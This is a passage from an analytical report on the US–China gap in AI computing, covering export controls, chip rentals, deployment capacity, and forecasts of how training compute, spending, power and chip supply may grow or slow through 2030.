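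Washington tightened its rules on foreign rentals at about the same time. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models because it lost access to chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the defences against distillation. Either the loss of chips or the defences could explain a wider gap. American developers also released much stronger models during the same weeks, so the timing alone is not enough to tell which change mattered most.

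Rentals provide a little over a fifth of the computing available to China in 2026. If leading developers lost the same share of their computing, the ratio would rise from 16 to about 20, and the lead predicted by the formula would grow by only about a month. The institute estimates that ending distillation entirely would add six months. Losing rented chips could have a much larger effect if the leading developers depend on them more than the country as a whole does.

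Anthropic, which has an interest in these policies, argues that closing both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. At 13-fold yearly growth and without distillation, the 16-fold ratio would already be enough for a 12-month lead, but a 24-month lead would require a ratio of about 170.

### A small lag and a large difference in deployment

The time lead depends on the logarithm of the hardware ratio, while the relative number of model copies each side can run depends on the ratio itself. If the American advantage doubled from 16-fold to 32-fold, the predicted lead would grow by only about three months, but American developers could run twice as many copies relative to their Chinese rivals.

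In Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1, 256 Ascend chips handled about 15,000 requests at once. At that rate, 100,000 chips could handle 6 million requests at once, and a rival with 16 times as much hardware could handle 96 million with the same model. Patel's comparison of a million automated hackers with a thousand illustrates this difference. A Chinese developer that matches an American model six months later can run equally capable hackers, but far fewer of them.

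Export controls affect a country's use of AI more than they affect any one training run, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues. DeepSeek needed 2,048 chips to train V3, less than a thousandth of China's stock, but it plans to run its current models on at least 160,000. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while America kept its advantage in total computing power. Chinese models were still months behind at the end of the year, but America has kept that advantage.

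Models that need less computing can offset part of a hardware disadvantage. If a Chinese model needs a quarter as much computing for each answer, a 16-fold disadvantage in chips becomes a fourfold disadvantage in the number of answers it can produce. Chan testified to a congressional committee in April 2026 that China focuses more than America on efficiency and wide adoption, partly because its companies lack computing and capital. A developer with those goals may accept a weaker model if it is much cheaper to run, so it trails the frontier partly by choice.

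Many Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Anyone can run these models on their own hardware, including American companies with the newest Nvidia chips, so the number of copies in the world does not depend on how many chips China has. This helps Chinese models spread abroad, but it does not give Chinese developers more computing power for their own research. The AI Security Institute also worries that attackers can use open models to find software flaws before the software's owners repair them.

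## Forecasts: what sustains growth in computing to 2030

The formula that converts a hardware ratio into a lead in months assumes that effective compute keeps growing about 13-fold a year. More than half of that growth comes from physical computing, and developers have expanded physical computing partly in ways they can use only once.

### The parts of the growth

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. In a separate analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI split a slightly slower trend, 4.2-fold a year, into three parts. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale.

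| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The three rates multiply to only about 3.6 because many models lack one of the figures. Utilization seems to have risen about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable data.

Using more chips and running them for longer both raise the cost of training. Together they increased the chip-hours in a leading run about 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold yearly growth in training budgets that Epoch AI reported in 2024. So nearly three quarters of the growth in training compute came from paying for more chip time, and about a quarter came from faster chips.

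### Growth that developers cannot repeat

Training runs will probably stop getting longer. A developer who wants to release a model on a given date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods. If algorithms improve a-fold a year and computing per dollar h-fold, the useful work in a run of L years is proportional to

L / (a × h)^L

This is largest when L = 1 / ln(a × h). With a at 3 and h at 1.35, the best length is 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate. If run length keeps growing at its recent rate of 1.4-fold a year, it will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. A halt in chip progress would barely help, because it would raise the best length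 only to 11 months.

Two other measures leave out run length and give similar rates. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, compares the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips due at OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in raw speed in four years, which the essay gives as 3.55-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the largest single data centre has been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year.

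The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20% to 30% of the world's operating computing power at the end of 2025, so they have room to keep growing faster than the chip industry. But if the top two started with 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

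Beyond that point, fourfold growth would require global capital spending on AI to more than double every year, despite better chips. Epoch AI suggests a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even just doubling each year would bring that to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

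### If spending stops growing

The table compares the recent trend with two other cases. In the first, the budget for the largest training run stops rising, but each year chips still deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar and algorithms still improve threefold, the rates used for the longest useful run. In the second, chips stop improving but budgets keep rising.

| Scenario | Physical computing, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Effective compute, yearly | Time for a tenfold gain |
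|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 10 months |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 11-fold | 12 months |
| Chips stop improving | 3.7-fold | 3-fold | 11-fold | 11 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.35-fold | 3-fold | 4.1-fold | 20 months |
| Spending stops growing, and algorithms slow in proportion | 1.35-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 55 months |

A halt in spending growth would slow the growth in computing far more than a halt in chip progress would. Using the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured for recent sales would raise the fourth row only from 4.1-fold to 4.5-fold. The assumption in the last row, that researchers need growing amounts of computing to find better algorithms, matters more. If they do, progress slows to a small fraction of its present rate.

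If the industry's capital spending stopped growing, this effect would take longer to appear, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running. Suppose spending has been growing 70% a year and then stays level. With the same improvement in chips, the total stock of computing power still grows by 76% in the first year, 58% in the second and 50% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. This is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" even if spending stops growing.

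### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training run. The study estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
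| Power on one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | batch size grows with the model | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit larger runs first, followed by chips.

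Power has so far grown faster than the 2024 study projected. Relying on utilities' forecasts, Epoch AI expected about 30 gigawatts for American AI data centres in 2030. It now expects them to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. New Carlisle has already passed the low end of the study's range for a single campus. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. The 2024 study projected that the best-supplied developer would use about 8 gigawatts for a single training run in 2030. OpenAI will have to divide its power between training and serving customers, so comparing its total with that figure somewhat overstates the power available for one run. Local shortages also still delay some sites.

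Chip supply is also ahead of schedule. The 2030 training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's stock, that stock must reach 100 million. Chip designers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in autumn 2027.

No known training run has come close to the data limit. The largest, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the study's lowest estimate for that limit. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens, over 30 times the largest known training set, and thought images and video might triple the supply. Developers can also generate text with existing models. The study roughly estimated that this would double the computing needed for a run, so a developer with spare chips could use them to make up for a shortage of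 data. The latency limit is just as distant, and later measurements of the critical batch size suggest it is further off than the study assumed.

The main forecast, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, is harder to check than the limits because developers may well have completed runs larger than Grok 4's without saying so. The forecast run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. If nobody exceeds Grok 4 by the end of 2026, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year for the next four years to reach that size.

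### Money, memory and packaging in 2026

In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Some of this pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep instead of chips. Axios reported that the industry was still not buying enough computing to meet demand.

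In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of those four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need reserves, loans or new investors to keep increasing their spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. Anthropic is an unusually favourable case, however, because its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that Epoch AI calls almost certainly unsustainable.

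Memory and packaging limit how quickly increased spending can produce more AI chips. Packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC planned in 2024 to expand its capacity for this by 60% a year through 2026. Forecasts for HBM growth were similar, at 45% to 60% a year, with some of the early growth coming from factory lines that had been making ordinary memory. The supply of processor wafers was less of a constraint. The 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity, so AI companies could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, until AI chips took up most of the capacity.

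The 2024 study assumed that the number of chips grows 60% a year and that each chip is 44% faster than the year before, which would make new computing capacity grow 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the observed rate is close to that, with quarterly additions growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, for which the company had recorded no sales by July.

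Demand is still running ahead of this, according to the newest figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. In the same quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it supplies to Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Their total computing power was twice that of the previous quarter's shipments, because Broadcom shipped 65% more chips and each was about a fifth faster. Peak speed also understates some gains from newer hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

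### Time horizons under a slowdown

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how slower growth in computing would affect time horizons.

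Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves as developers run experiments. After an adjustment period

growth in efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in experimental computing

Here λ is the return on extra experiments and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's computing, it follows that

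growth in time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth in computing

where e is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute, and growth is on a logarithmic scale. Because the horizon and OpenAI's computing both grew at steady rates from about 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that e is constant. Halving the growth of computing would then halve the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes built with the same methods. After allowing for differences between families and tests, a single value of e explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training data. They estimated e at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest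 models, and they do not regard the test as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. In a version that takes full account of the levelling-off, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

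These delays depend on the assumption that computing, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Including human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly. If staff numbers kept growing at OpenAI's past rate, halving the growth of computing would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The model's assumptions rule out a software intelligence explosion, so its results cannot be evidence against one.

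The dates also rest on an outdated trend. Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated about four months for the 80% horizon. Growth in OpenAI's computing sped up much less, from a little over threefold a year to about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Strict proportionality between the two growth rates therefore looks doubtful. Better algorithms, or a shift of computing towards reinforcement learning, could account for the difference. A slowdown in hardware would probably still delay progress, but the delay could be much shorter than the model implies.

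### When growth might slow

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Training runs should reach their longest useful length at about that time. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown slightly later.

In 2025 Epoch AI gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. Investors unsure of their returns will want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, and each expansion takes longer than the last. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year of delay. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth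 around 2030, but with the delays Epoch AI expected this to take until about 2035.

There is little sign yet of a slowdown in computing growth. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. Investors have apparently been willing to commit to new projects before earlier ones finished. Developers can also build data centers faster than usual, as xAI did with Colossus. But no developer has yet needed new chip factories built mainly for itself, and those take the longest to build.

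Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that continued growth would make digital services and analysis increasingly abundant by the end of the decade, with less progress in physical research such as drug trials. Others expect AI to speed up its own development. Frontier developers already use their models to build the next ones, which Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) call an early form of recursive self-improvement in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group. This could make algorithms improve more than threefold a year even while spending is flat, unless automated researchers also need large experiments.

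### Who gains if chips stop improving

Slower chip progress would help a lagging chipmaker only if the leader stalled first. Huawei is likely to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030, but only because Nvidia keeps improving its chips. If Nvidia's chips stayed at Rubin's speed, Huawei's published plans would reduce the gap in FP8 speed from 17.5-fold with the 950DT to about fivefold with the 970 in late 2028. A physical limit on the smallest transistors would stop TSMC, but Chinese factories face an earlier limit because they lack EUV machines.

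Developers with the most capital would also gain, because their old chips would keep their value. Suppose a company has spent the same amount on chips in each of the past four years. A newcomer could buy an equal stock today for 2.7 years' worth of that spending if computing per dollar had improved 1.35-fold a year, but would need the full four years' worth if it had not improved. This would currently favour American companies, five of which held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

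For China the two effects work against each other, because its chipmakers would get closer to Nvidia while its developers would find it harder to match the hardware Americans have accumulated. A general slowdown would also lengthen the American lead. If effective compute grew 4.1-fold a year instead of 13-fold, the 16-fold hardware ratio would equal a lead of 24 months instead of 13, not counting any help from distillation. The difference in capability would be no larger, but Chinese developers would take longer to close it. They would gain overall only if Chinese factories could make comparable chips in much larger numbers.

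Cheap power would matter somewhat more in such a world because owners would replace chips less often. That would spread the purchase price over more years and raise electricity's share of the total cost. Goujon and colleagues already consider energy the main limit on AI data centres outside China.

They doubt, however, that data-centre hardware will decide the competition. Their study compares two futures for the United States and its allies in 2035, "winning" and "game over". They argue that by the 2030s, secure access to critical inputs and trust in connected systems will matter far more than how much hardware each side has at a given moment. They rate the allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and the two sides as level in AI models. On this view, China could do well with cheap open models in factories,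 robots and vehicles while still short of accelerators, provided that foreign markets stay open to it. The allies' prospects depend on pooling their demand and production, and on deterring China from cutting off materials such as magnets and batteries, a threat that would remain even if the number of chips China can install were capped.
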